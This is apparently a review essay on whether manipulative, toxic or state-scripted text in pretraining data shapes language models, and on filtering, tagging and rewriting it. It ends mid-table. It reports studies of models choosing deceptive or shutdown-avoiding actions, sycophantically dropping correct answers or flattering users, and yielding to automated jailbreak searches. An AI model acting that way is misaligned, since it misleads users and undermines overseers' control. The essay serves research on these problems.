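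After a model was retrained on only 6,400 scripted articles, GPT-4o picked the retrained model's answer as the more favourable one almost 80 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no change. This figure doesn't measure how much more favourable the answers were. All three corpora made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the largest effect, so some of the change comes from training on Chinese text of any kind and some is specific to the scripted articles.

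The researchers illustrate the difference with the question "Is China an autocracy?" The original model and the one trained on general web text answered yes. The model trained on non-scripted news called the system a hybrid, and the one trained on scripted news called China a democratic country. Their other examples are less clear-cut. When asked whether local elections in China are fair, all four models answered that they were, at least to some extent.

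Waight and colleagues present the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism and don't claim it reproduces commercial training. They trained the model on the scripted articles last, before training it to follow instructions, and text used late in training tends to have more influence. The effect was weaker when the instructions were in Chinese, so post-training in the same language may undo part of the effect. The main results held when the researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model.

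The researchers could not retrain commercial models, so they compared those models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants read pairs of GPT-3.5 answers, translated into the same language, without knowing which answer came from the Chinese question. For questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable 75.3 per cent of the time, compared with 52.8 per cent for questions about other subjects.

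On a companion website, Waight and colleagues repeat this kind of comparison with current models and find the same pattern. But the comparison is weaker evidence about the cause than the training experiment, because Chinese writing not influenced by the state could also be more favorable to China than English writing is.

The comparison between scripted and non-scripted news is close to a test of wording, because the articles match in topic, year and length. However, a script determines an article's claims as well as its phrasing, and GPT-4o rated only how favourable the answers were. The model that called China a democracy had learned a claim, much as the models in the medical study by Alber and colleagues learned false claims about vaccines. Neither study measured whether the models became more likely to use loaded language or to mislead people about other subjects.

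### How descriptions of AI systems change a model's choices

*Alignment Pretraining*, in which Tice and colleagues varied what the training text contained about AI, comes closer to measuring a disposition. The models chose between an acceptable and an unacceptable action in scenarios on subjects such as deception, sycophancy and avoiding shutdown.

For about two thirds of the 4,174 scenarios, the researchers had also generated thousands of synthetic documents in which AI systems faced similar situations. They held back the rest to test whether any effect extended beyond the situations in the documents. The table shows the share of the base models' choices that were unacceptable.

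| Pretraining corpus | Scenarios with similar synthetic documents | Scenarios held back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus about 1% on badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus about 1% on well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The last column is the better test of a general disposition. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs had a large effect in that column, while adding documents about badly behaved AIs had none. Removing the existing discussion of AI also helped.

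Much of the difference between the model trained with good examples and the one trained on ordinary text remained after post-training (9 per cent against 34). More surprisingly, the model trained with extra bad examples behaved better than the ordinary one after the same post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later.

The researchers trained only one model on each corpus because every run took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, so they could not measure how much results vary by chance. They also acknowledge that choosing between two written options is much simpler than advising a real user.

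Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found a much less durable effect. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 synthetic documents that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals. The model scored 77 per cent on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40 per cent for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. The advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 examples of unrelated instructions.

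The amount of text may explain why the two results differ. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents, roughly a thousand times as many as Brazilek and Tidmarsh used. If so, a small amount of manipulative text scattered through a corpus might have little effect on how a model behaves after post-training.

In both experiments, the added documents described AI systems, and Tice and colleagues argue that a model learns from such text how an AI assistant is likely to behave. A newspaper column by a human journalist does not show how an AI assistant behaves. A model might still generalise from human writers to assistants, but neither experiment tests that.

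Brazilek and Tidmarsh report that documents appealing to trusted institutions were especially effective at making the model more compassionate. A persuasion technique may therefore help a text change a model's values, but that doesn't mean the model will use the technique on its users.

### Where sycophancy comes from

Researchers have traced sycophancy through the stages of training more closely than any other disposition related to manipulation. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) review an earlier disagreement over whether models are already sycophantic after pretraining. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already tended to agree with opinions users had stated, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback neither created nor removed the tendency. But in 2023 the blogger nostalgebraist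 repeated one of the tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) argues that post-training contributes to sycophancy. People who compare answers often prefer a well-written one that agrees with them, so training on their choices could reward agreement. In one experiment, reinforcement learning made a 52-billion-parameter model more likely to change its answers and feedback to suit the user, but had no clear effect on how often the model repeated a user's mistakes.

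In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. The table shows the results averaged across the models.

| Sycophantic behaviour | Base model | After training on example conversations | After training on preferred answers | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct answer when the user argues | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
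| Siding with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Flattering or sparing the user when giving advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

The base models already sided with the user well over half the time. Most of the later increase came from training on example conversations. Training on people's preferences added little on average, and raised sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test. However, Yang and colleagues point out that other models, already trained on human preferences, wrote many of the example conversations. People's taste for agreement could therefore have reached the new models indirectly.

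They also looked for the training text that most resembles sycophancy. In each model, they found a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes agreeing with a user from disagreeing, and measured how strongly samples of training text produced it. Pretraining documents scored lowest in all three model families. Sets of example conversations scored highest, often ones that describe named people and contain cheerful words such as "pleased" and "glad".

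The measure may partly reflect cheerfulness, and a sample of a few thousand documents is too small to show much about rare types such as propaganda. Still, the results give no sign that ordinary web pages are a major source of sycophancy.

### Deferring to a claim and giving way to an objection

Yao and colleagues argue that earlier studies disagreed partly because they measured two different behaviours. One is deferring to a claim included with the question, such as "I think the answer is B." The other is dropping an answer after the user objects to it. They tested both with multiple-choice questions on 13 models from five families, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

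They also separated how much a claim influences a model from how sure the model was beforehand. Let p(own) be the probability that the model gives to its own answer, and p(suggested) the probability of the answer in the claim. Then

gap = log p(own) − log p(suggested)

push = gap before the claim − gap after it.

The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose one model gives its own answer a probability of 60 per cent and the suggested one 20 per cent, a gap of 1.1. Another gives them 90 and 3 per cent, a gap of 3.4. If a user's claim pushes both models by 1.5, only the first can change its answer, although the claim influenced both equally.

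This distinction matters because post-training made the models much surer of their answers. They therefore changed fewer answers in response to a claim than their base models did, even though the claim often influenced them as much or more.

Every base model already deferred to claims, and gave more weight to a professor's claims than to a usually wrong stranger's. But a sentence that only mentioned an option, "One of the listed options is B", had between half and all of the effect of a professor's claim. Much of this deference may therefore be a response to seeing the letter rather than sycophancy.

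When the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," the base models mostly kept their correct answers, dropping at most a fifth of them in nearly every group of questions. Released models dropped more than half of the answers they had held loosely, and between 6 and 52 per cent of those they had held most firmly. Only one model family had a measurable base model and could also be tested straight after training on example conversations. Its tendency to drop answers when challenged was already strong at that stage.

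This seems to conflict with the result from Yang and colleagues, whose base models dropped correct answers 68 per cent of the time, but the tests differ. Their tests used written answers and objections that added arguments and citations, while the objection here gave no reason. A base model that changes its answer after reading a citation may be responding to the apparent evidence rather than to the user's displeasure.

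Deference also develops early. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) reports that suggested answers began to affect OLMo 2 within a few billion tokens, a tiny part of its pretraining. Yao and colleagues cite a study by Moskvoretskii and colleagues of persona vectors, which are patterns of internal activity associated with a character trait. In that study, a vector for sycophancy appeared very early in Olmo 3's pretraining and carried over to the finished model. The vector shows that the model can represent sycophancy, but it doesn't establish that the model behaves sycophantically.

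These findings are evidence that part of sycophancy comes from pretraining, but not that filtering out manipulative text would prevent it. Later sentences in ordinary documents usually agree with earlier ones, so a model predicts them better if it gives weight to what has already been stated, especially by an expert. It could learn to do this from textbooks and encyclopedias as easily as from propaganda.

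### Persuasive style with and without a request

Sycophancy tests measure how easily a user can sway a model. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Yao and colleagues tested whether a model manipulates users, and a model that resists every objection could still frighten or mislead people.

Models can write manipulatively on request, as Jose and colleagues found when they prompted three of them to produce propaganda. Much of this skill probably comes from pretraining, since it exposes a model to far more examples than post-training does. But a model trained on no propaganda might still write it fairly well by combining emotive language from novels with the structure of ordinary opinion columns.

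Post-training may explain why an assistant uses that skill without being asked, because it teaches the model which of its many possible ways of writing to use with users. If the people who compare answers prefer confident or emotive ones, training could reward persuasive devices, just as it may reward agreement. This explanation is plausible, but the sycophancy results don't establish it.

### How to vary manipulative style alone

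Waight and colleagues changed what their documents claimed about China, while Tice and colleagues and Brazilek and Tidmarsh changed what theirs said about AI. To test manipulative style alone, an experiment would have to keep the facts and conclusions the same and change only the way the writer argues. For the bus lane, the documents could look like this:

| | Plain wording | Manipulative wording |
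|---|---|---|
| Against the lane | "The council should scrap the bus lane. It cost £600,000 and saves the average passenger 40 seconds." | "This reckless lane cost £600,000 and saves a pathetic 40 seconds. Scrap it now, before they ruin us." |
| For the lane | "The council should keep the bus lane. It cost £600,000 and saves the average passenger 40 seconds." | "Only the heartless would scrap a £600,000 lane that saves 40 precious seconds. Keep it, or betray the poor." |

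Researchers would write such sets of documents on thousands of subjects. They would train one model on the plain documents and another on the manipulative ones, with equal numbers for and against each proposal. Both training sets would contain the same facts and an even balance of opinions, so a difference between the models would probably come from the wording. Wording and content aren't perfectly separated, since "before they ruin us" makes a vague claim as well as appealing to fear, but the documents on the other side make similar claims in the opposite direction.

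A third model could train on emphatic but honest writing, such as the fair version of the column against the bus lane. If it changed as much as the model trained on manipulative text, the cause would be emotive language in general, and a filter for manipulation would target the wrong property.

Misleading omissions need a separate comparison, because leaving out a fact changes the content. One set of calm articles could include all the important facts, and another could leave out the facts that favour one side. Half of the incomplete articles would favour one side and half the other, so that the model wouldn't simply learn one set of opinions.

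The researchers would give all the models the same post-training, then test stance, style and disposition separately. To test disposition, they would ask the models for advice on subjects that the documents never mentioned. Judges would then look for pressure, flattery and missing facts in the answers, without knowing which model wrote each one. To have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in manipulative answers from 5 to 7 per cent, the researchers would need about 2,200 answers from each model. They would also need several training runs for each set of documents, because two runs on the same documents can differ by chance.

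Adding the documents at the end of pretraining would take much less computation than training each model from scratch. Tice and colleagues did this with their documents about well-behaved AIs, in one billion tokens of extra training, half of it synthetic. After post-training, those models made unacceptable choices 15.2 per cent of the time, close to the 13.2 per cent for models that had seen such documents throughout. At the rate of their full runs, a billion tokens would take about 36 processor hours instead of 20,000, so a university could afford even 20 runs.

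Text concentrated late in training probably affects a model more than the same text scattered through a corpus, so a positive result would need confirmation in a full pretraining run. A clear negative result would be strong evidence against the third premise, because manipulative writing would not have changed the model's disposition even under conditions that made a change more likely.

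## What a model loses when manipulative text is removed

The fourth premise of the argument for filtering is that removal helps without costing the model knowledge or the ability to resist manipulation. Critics can object as follows:

1. A model learns to recognise manipulation from examples of it.
2. A filter removes many of those examples from pretraining.
3. Nothing later in training replaces them.
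4. So a filtered model will be worse at recognising manipulation and resisting it.

Recognising manipulation and resisting it are separate abilities, and both differ from producing manipulative text. A model has to recognise manipulation when a user pastes in the newspaper column about the bus lane and asks whether it is fair. If a user spends several messages pressing the columnist's case, the model has to resist, keeping a well-founded answer unless it hears a good reason to change it. A model could identify every technique in the column and still give way to a user who uses the same ones.

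### Toxicity filters and recognition

The closest evidence concerns toxic text, which is insulting, obscene or threatening. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of two public corpora. They made some of these versions by removing documents that scored above a cut-off on Perspective API, a tool that estimates from 0 to 1 how likely a text is to be toxic. The models trained on the most heavily filtered versions were the least likely to write toxic text, but they were also the worst at identifying it.

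Every model had further training on labelled toxic and harmless examples before the identification test. This training did not make up for what the filter had removed, which supports the third step of the objection.

The filters also affected scores on tests unrelated to toxicity. The table shows the change in average question-answering scores for models trained on C4, one of the corpora.

| Documents removed | Share of C4 kept | Change in average score |
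|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| Toxicity below 0.06 | 92% | +1.7% |

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the losses could come from having less text of any kind. The last row is weak evidence against this, because that model also had less text but did better. Removing the least toxic documents also gave the best results for identifying toxicity on every dataset.

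The loss in identification may be modest, though. In a related experiment, the researchers removed all the books from their other corpus, the Pile. Books score unusually high for toxicity on Perspective because many contain strong language and sex. Without them, the measure of toxic writing fell by 6.2 per cent and the identification score by 1.3 per cent.

### Toxic text that made models easier to correct

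Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added toxic text instead of removing it, so that the training data would not shrink. They trained models of about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4, roughly 20 billion tokens, mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The share of 4chan ranged from 0 to 25 per cent, and they trained two models for each mixture.

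Models trained on more 4chan text were better at identifying toxicity. They also wrote more toxic text at first, but the researchers could correct them more easily. The table shows toxicity scores from 0 to 100 for responses to one set of prompts. Steering means shifting the model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxicity while the model writes.

| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
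|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to avoid toxic content | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Training on example conversations | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The benefit of including 4chan text was large for steering and for training on preferred answers, but small for training on example conversations. Above 10 per cent, extra 4chan text made the steered models more toxic again. Strong steering made the model trained with 10 per cent 4chan text clearly worse at predicting ordinary text. Weak steering did little harm to its predictions, and still left it less toxic than the C4-only model was under strong steering.

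Li and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. A model represents a concept roughly as a direction in its internal activity, and because it has more concepts than independent directions, some of them overlap. They define

entanglement of concept i = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j,

where each v is a direction with length 1. If the directions for toxicity and medicine have an overlap of 0.8, pushing the model one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units along the medical direction and could spoil its medical answers. With an overlap of 0.3, the same push would do much less damage.

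In a toy model with 12 concepts and only four dimensions, a concept became less entangled with the others as its share of the training data grew. The evidence from the larger models is weaker. Simple classifiers trained to detect toxicity from the activity of individual parts of each model had an average accuracy only about one percentage point higher when 25 per cent of the model's training data came from 4chan than when none did.

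The experiment's design limits what a developer can conclude in two ways. Text from 4chan differs from C4 in slang and subject matter as well as in toxicity, so something other than the toxicity may have helped. The experiment also compares cleaned web text with and without added concentrated abuse, whereas a developer has to decide whether to remove toxic pages scattered through a corpus.

### How far toxicity resembles manipulation

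Like toxicity, manipulation can occur in writing on any subject. The two also overlap, since an insult can count as both toxicity and name calling. A model that saw little crude propaganda in pretraining could therefore be worse at identifying it, as Longpre and colleagues' models were with toxic text.

The comparison works less well for polished deception. A toxic post usually contains recognisably toxic words, but the traders' brief about the bus lane has no such markers. Detecting what is wrong with the brief requires the fact that takings fell in other towns too, which a model would not learn from thousands of similar briefs. For misleading omissions, a filter may do more harm by removing facts than by removing examples of manipulation.

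### Why a topic is easier to remove than a style

Filtering can work well when the target is a body of knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of models with 6.9 billion parameters. They had a language model compile a list of technical terms from biology papers, then removed every document containing at least two of those terms. This took out 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents.

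One version of a test of the unwanted knowledge made the models judge each possible answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. Their scores on tests of unrelated knowledge and common sense hardly changed. Even after further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant papers, the filtered models still knew less about the subject than the unfiltered one.

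These results are more impressive because the filter was crude. For the final stage of pretraining, the researchers also tried running flagged documents through a classifier as a second check. It cleared nearly half of them, reducing the share removed from 9.4 to 5.0 per cent. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by EleutherAI, one of the organisations behind the project, concludes that removing too little is a more common concern than removing too much.

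That conclusion may not apply to manipulation. None of the general tests covered recognising propaganda or following a political argument, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that filtering could affect behaviour in ways standard tests don't measure.

A style is also harder to remove than facts about a topic. Facts about a particular virus appear in relatively few documents, which share rare technical words. If a filter removes nearly all of those documents, the model cannot learn the facts elsewhere. Manipulative writing has no such shared vocabulary and can be about any subject, including vaccines, pensions or bus lanes. If 2 per cent of a corpus of 6.5 billion documents were manipulative and a filter caught 80 per cent of those, 26 million would remain. Honest writing would also contain many of the same devices, so the model would probably learn to write manipulatively anyway.

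Missing 26 million manipulative examples weakens the case for filtering. It also weakens the objection that filtering makes models worse at recognizing manipulation, because that many examples might be enough to learn what manipulation looks like. But the toxicity filters must have missed some documents too, and the models still became worse at identifying toxic text.

O'Brien and colleagues draw a similar distinction between knowledge and tendencies. They suspect, though they say this is speculation, that filtering works for precise facts in a small part of the corpus, but that a model may need to have seen toxic behaviour to avoid it. If they are right, a tendency to frighten or flatter users would be more like toxicity than like knowledge of biology, and a model may need to have seen manipulative text to avoid it. The experiment by Tice and colleagues also favours adding text over removing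 it, since examples of well-behaved AI systems did more good than filtering.

Developers can supply some of the missing knowledge after training. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models did almost as well as the unfiltered one. A developer could give a filtered model definitions and examples of propaganda techniques before asking it to assess a text. This might work less well, because finding an answer in a passage is easier than judging whether an appeal to fear is justified.

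### Whether pretraining makes models harder to argue with

The sycophancy studies by Yang, Yao and their colleagues showed that users can argue both base models and finished assistants out of correct answers. Post-training made models somewhat more resistant to objections backed by arguments, but less resistant to objections without them.

A base model and the assistant made from it have the same pretraining, so later training must account for the difference between them. Pretraining could still explain why both give in as often as they do. Neither study varied the amount of manipulative text in the training data, so neither can show whether training on more of it would have helped.

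Filtering could also weaken resistance less directly, by making a model less sure of the truth. If a filter removed many heated articles about bus lanes, along with the evidence they contain, the model might be less confident in a correct answer. A weaker push from the user would then be enough to change that answer, on the measure Yao and colleagues used.

Some evidence also comes from deliberate attacks on models' safety training. According to O'Brien and colleagues, two earlier projects, *Safety Pretraining* and the 4chan study, found that models trained on filtered text were sometimes easier to attack, even after safety training.

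In the 4chan study, researchers used an automated search for wording that makes a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, it succeeded 80 per cent of the time against the C4-only model and 82 per cent against the one with 10 per cent 4chan. With strong steering, the rates were 46 and 38.5 per cent. The last difference is 15 of the 200 requests, so it could be due to chance. These attacks also don't try to persuade the model, so they are weak evidence about how it would respond to flattery or a misleading argument.

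### Histories, speeches and quoted propaganda

A manipulation filter would also remove honest documents, and classifiers are especially likely to flag those that quote propaganda. A low average false-alarm rate can hide how often this happens. In an invented corpus of a million documents, 20,000 are manipulative and 10,000 are harmless political speeches, histories and studies of propaganda. If the filter wrongly flags 60 per cent of those 10,000 and 4.4 per cent of the other harmless documents, its average false-alarm rate is about 5 per cent.

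| Harmless documents | Number | Wrongly flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches, histories and studies of propaganda | 10,000 | 6,000 | 60% |
| Everything else | 970,000 | 42,680 | 4.4% |
| Total | 980,000 | 48,680 | 5.0% |

A developer who checked only the total would not notice that most of the first group had been removed. Some of those documents may be the best material for learning to recognise manipulation. A history that reprints a wartime poster and explains why people believed it probably teaches a model more than the poster alone.

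Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, studied what existing filters for harmful text remove. They reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and datasets to see which filters developers use, then tried seven on English pages from Common Crawl. They counted how many mentions of named people each filter removed, grouping people by gender and by whether they were Western or "post-colonial", a category that includes ethnic minorities such as African Americans. Four of the filters gave these results:

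| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of obscene words | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| List of hate-speech terms | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Toxicity classifier (FastText) | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |

The first three filters removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. Pornography partly explains this, since "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed. Many developers would want to remove such pages, but other removals are harder to defend. The most frequent matches for the list of hate-speech terms included "slave" and "married to", so a filter using that list could easily discard histories of slavery and ordinary biographies.

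The filters also differed in what they flagged as harmful. A second toxicity classifier flagged only 36 per cent of the sentences that the FastText classifier had flagged. The filter that selected pages resembling Wikipedia removed 15 per cent of all sentences but less than 10 per cent of those that the word lists and toxicity classifiers had flagged as harmful, which is fewer than random removal at the same rate would have caught.

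Stranisci and Hardmeier counted only named people, and none of their filters were designed to detect manipulation. But if toxicity filters differ this much in what they flag, two manipulation filters could well remove different speeches and histories. Before choosing between them, a developer would need to read a sample of what each one removed, particularly on politics and history.

### Whether such filters help censors

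Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that censors can use the same methods developers use to make models safe, because those methods work equally well for anyone's values. Filtering pretraining data is expensive and requires control of the whole training process, but it changes a model more fundamentally than other methods do. A model that has never read about an event cannot describe it unless someone supplies the information later. Users may not notice this gap, whereas they can see when a model refuses to answer.

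The paper cites a 2024 *Financial Times* report that Chinese companies begin by removing "problematic" information from training data and compiling lists of forbidden keywords. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, has also developed a "mainstream values corpus" for training models.

A manipulation classifier could be more useful to a censor than a keyword list. Keywords can remove references to a massacre, but they are poor at identifying a point of view. Ball and Hackemann note that filters based on trained models can remove viewpoints and are becoming easier to build. A government could take a classifier designed to find manipulative arguments, retrain it with dissidents' essays as the examples of manipulation, and describe the result as protection against propaganda.

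Ball and Hackemann acknowledge that a government that wants to censor models can simply ban foreign ones, as China has done. Training a small classifier on a large model's labels is also a widely known method, so withholding one classifier would not delay a determined government for long. But they are also concerned about companies that quietly adjust models to suit their owners, and a ready-made classifier would make that easier.

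An unfiltered corpus can still carry the effects of censorship. Waight and colleagues found news articles scripted by the Chinese state in a widely used corpus, and training on such articles made a model's answers more favourable to the government. Ball and Hackemann cite this work as evidence that a censor can influence models it does not control. Removing copies of scripted articles would reduce that influence, but the developer would then have to decide which governments' material to remove.

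Such decisions would be easier to challenge if developers published the filter, its instructions and a sample of the removed documents. Outsiders could then check whether the filter removed one side's arguments more often than the other's. Ball and Hackemann recommend similar disclosure, at least to independent auditors, and competition between models so that no single developer's choices dominate. But Stranisci and Hardmeier found that most developers do not release what others would need to reproduce their filters. Disclosure rules also offer little protection when the government responsible for enforcing them is doing the censoring.

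## Tagging or rewriting manipulative documents instead of deleting them

Deleting manipulative documents also removes any facts they contain and examples that could help a model recognise manipulation. A developer can avoid some of that loss by tagging or rewriting the documents instead.

### How tagging works

Tagging, also called conditional training, puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each segment of the training text, depending on whether a classifier scores the segment above a threshold. The developer later starts the model's output with the "good" marker.

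The model learns the probability of a text given its tag, p(text | tag). Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain the advantage with a corpus that mixes Wikipedia and Reddit. A model without tags has to guess from the preceding words which source it is reading, so its prediction is a weighted average:

p(next word | context) = the sum over sources of p(next word | context, source) × p(source | context).

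Suppose "reckless" follows "The council's" 10 per cent of the time in manipulative columns and 0.5 per cent of the time in plain ones. If the earlier text suggests a 40 per cent chance that the column is manipulative, a model trained without tags gives "reckless" a probability of 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.005, or 4.3 per cent. If a heated opening raises the chance that the column is manipulative to 90 per cent, the probability of "reckless" rises to about 9 per cent. A model that starts from the "good" marker would stay at 0.5 per cent in both cases.

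A heated prompt can still pull a tagged model towards heated language, because real models don't fully separate the influence of the tags from that of the prompt. Castillo and colleagues therefore feed the tags through a separate part of the network that the text cannot alter. Their 3-billion-parameter model followed its tags even under hostile prompts that made other steering methods fail on comparable models.

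They also replace "good" and "bad" with 844 tags, taken from patterns in another model's internal activity. A developer who chooses a few tags before pretraining has to repeat pretraining to add another. A developer who tagged only loaded language, for example, could not later use the tags to steer a model away from misleading omissions.

### Tagging compared with dropping and weighting

In 2023, Korbak and colleagues compared tagging with standard training and four other methods: dropping documents, two kinds of weighting, and "unlikelihood" training, which lowers the probability of the tokens in bad segments. They trained tiny models, with 124 million parameters, on 3.3 billion tokens. They wanted the models to produce less toxic text, less personal information, and code that followed a style guide.

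Tagging reduced the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. It offered the best trade-off between toxicity and general ability, which the researchers measured by how closely a model's predictions matched GPT-3's. Dropping ranked first or second at reducing unwanted text in all three tasks, but it lowered general ability more than any other method in two of them. Weighting reduced unwanted text only slightly and still lowered general ability a lot. Unlikelihood training worked well only against toxicity.

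Tagging worked better when it started earlier. For personal information, the score (lower is better) was 0.0013 with tags throughout pretraining, 0.0018 when tagging began halfway through, and 0.0023 when it covered only the last tenth. An automated search for provocative prompts still made every model's output worse, and the scores had not stopped rising after ten rounds.

The same classifier scored both the training text and the models' output, so the experiment shows that a tagged model avoids text the classifier flags. If a classifier for manipulation were weak, a model could do well on such a test by avoiding words like "reckless" while writing calm, misleading briefs.

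### Web addresses as tags

A developer can also use a document's web address as its tag, which requires no classifier. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the site's address before each document for the first 90 per cent of training and left it out for the last 10 per cent. Without that final phase, the model did much worse on prompts that had no address.

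The addresses made training more efficient. A model with 1.6 billion parameters reached the same average test score after 160 billion tokens as a standard model did after 240 billion. The researchers could also steer the model by starting a prompt with an address. Wikipedia's address made its output less toxic. On one test of common sense, the model scored 60.9 per cent with the address of a trivia site and 53.6 per cent with 4chan's.

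Random codes improved training as much as the addresses did, so the benefit seems to come mainly from marking which documents share a source. A developer could therefore tag pages by site without deciding which sites are credible, and choose later which address the model should imitate. But a site tag, like a site rating, would not distinguish the newspaper's column about the bus lane from its match reports.

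Training with tags can also make models worse at inferring a text's hidden properties from a short passage, as *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found in experiments with artificial grammars. This could matter in practice because users often write short prompts without any tag.

### Whether models believe text with a trusted tag

Tags may affect which claims a model accepts as well as how it writes. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this by replacing the names of famous people with random strings. The training text included definitions, such as "xyz" means Cleopatra, and questions and answers about "xyz". Definitions with one tag always matched the answers, and those with another tag never did.

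The researchers then trained the model on new definitions, some tagged reliable and others unreliable, without any questions. The model later answered questions about the new names better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small, but it was larger when the researchers asked directly who "xyz" was. On those direct questions, the model did even better when the definitions had carried a tag it had not seen before, which the researchers cannot explain. The model may have learned to discount definitions with the unreliable tag more than to trust those with the reliable one.

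The effect disappeared when the tags were right only half the time. When they were right 95 per cent of the time, the model relied more on the tag than on whether a definition fitted the answers. That could be a problem if labels miss omissions, because a model might learn the implied claim in the traders' brief more strongly if a classifier marked the brief "good" than if it were untagged. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories could similarly seem reliable to a model because many documents support one another. Their data was artificial, so the size of the effect in ordinary pretraining is unknown.

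### Three ways to rewrite the bus-lane column

A developer can rewrite a manipulative document by neutralising its wording, adding context or a critique, or paraphrasing the whole text.

*Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text* (2019) uses Wikipedia edits to develop programs for neutralising. In one example, a headline about the US senator John McCain changes from "exposed" to "described". "Exposed" presupposes that the accusation against him is true, while "described" only reports that someone made it. Dadu (2020), in *Towards Detection of Subjective Bias using Contextualized Word Embeddings*, notes that this work concentrated on changes to single words. A more thorough rewriter might turn the column into this:

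> The council's bus lane is affecting the high street. Shop takings fell 12 per cent in March. Many economists oppose the scheme. The council should act soon to protect the high street.

The new version drops the loaded words and the threat, so a technique classifier would probably pass it. But it still uses the 12 per cent figure to suggest that the lane caused the fall, and readers no longer have the angry tone to put them on their guard. "Many economists" is easier to believe than "every serious economist", though the column has no more evidence for it. The rewriter has turned crude deception into something like the traders' brief. By contrast, the honest version of the column kept "reckless" and corrected the false impression about takings.

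Deleting only the marked words would have a similar result. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found that removing medical tokens made it easier to train a model to refuse medical questions than removing whole documents did. But removing "reckless" and "strangling" from the column would leave the figure for takings unchanged.

Another option is to keep the column and add a note:

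> *Note:* The column names no economists and gives no evidence that the bus lane caused the fall. Takings fell just as much in towns without bus lanes, and they recovered here in April.

Training on this version would expose a model to the manipulative language, the correction and the reason for the correction. But the rewriter needs outside information to write the second sentence. From the column alone, it could point out the lack of evidence but not supply the missing figures. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a related method, in which developers add reflections to selected documents, and compares it with removing harmful documents.

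A full paraphrase could report the columnist's claims without endorsing them:

> A newspaper columnist wants the council to act against a bus lane. The columnist suggests that the lane caused a 12 per cent fall in shop takings in March, but offers no evidence. The columnist also says that economists oppose the scheme, without naming any.

This version makes the implied claim explicit, which makes it easier for readers to question. It still lacks the figures for other towns, and it gives the model no example of loaded language. A small slip in the rewriting, such as "The bus lane caused a 12 per cent fall in takings", could also make the document worse by stating as fact something the column only implied.

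Researchers have developed rewriting mostly for toxic text. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, have a model find toxic passages in a corpus and reword them while preserving their meaning. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) reports that a sufficiently trained general model can do this without a specialised classifier. Preserving the meaning makes sense for an insult attached to a reasonable opinion, but a misleading column reworded this way would still be misleading.

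### Filtering, rewriting and tags in one model

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini and colleagues combined all three treatments in a 1.7-billion-parameter model, adding them one at a time. They scored text for harm from 0 to 5, kept text that scored 0, and rewrote text that scored 1 to 3. They used text that scored 4 or 5 as the basis for dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and for educational articles about why such requests are wrong.

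The researchers tagged unsafe passages by inserting a warning marker at random places, covering 5 per cent of the text's length. When the finished model writes, a program compares possible continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the marker.

The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests. The researchers measured this after safety training followed by further training on maths problems, because all the models refused nearly every request straight after safety training.

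| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
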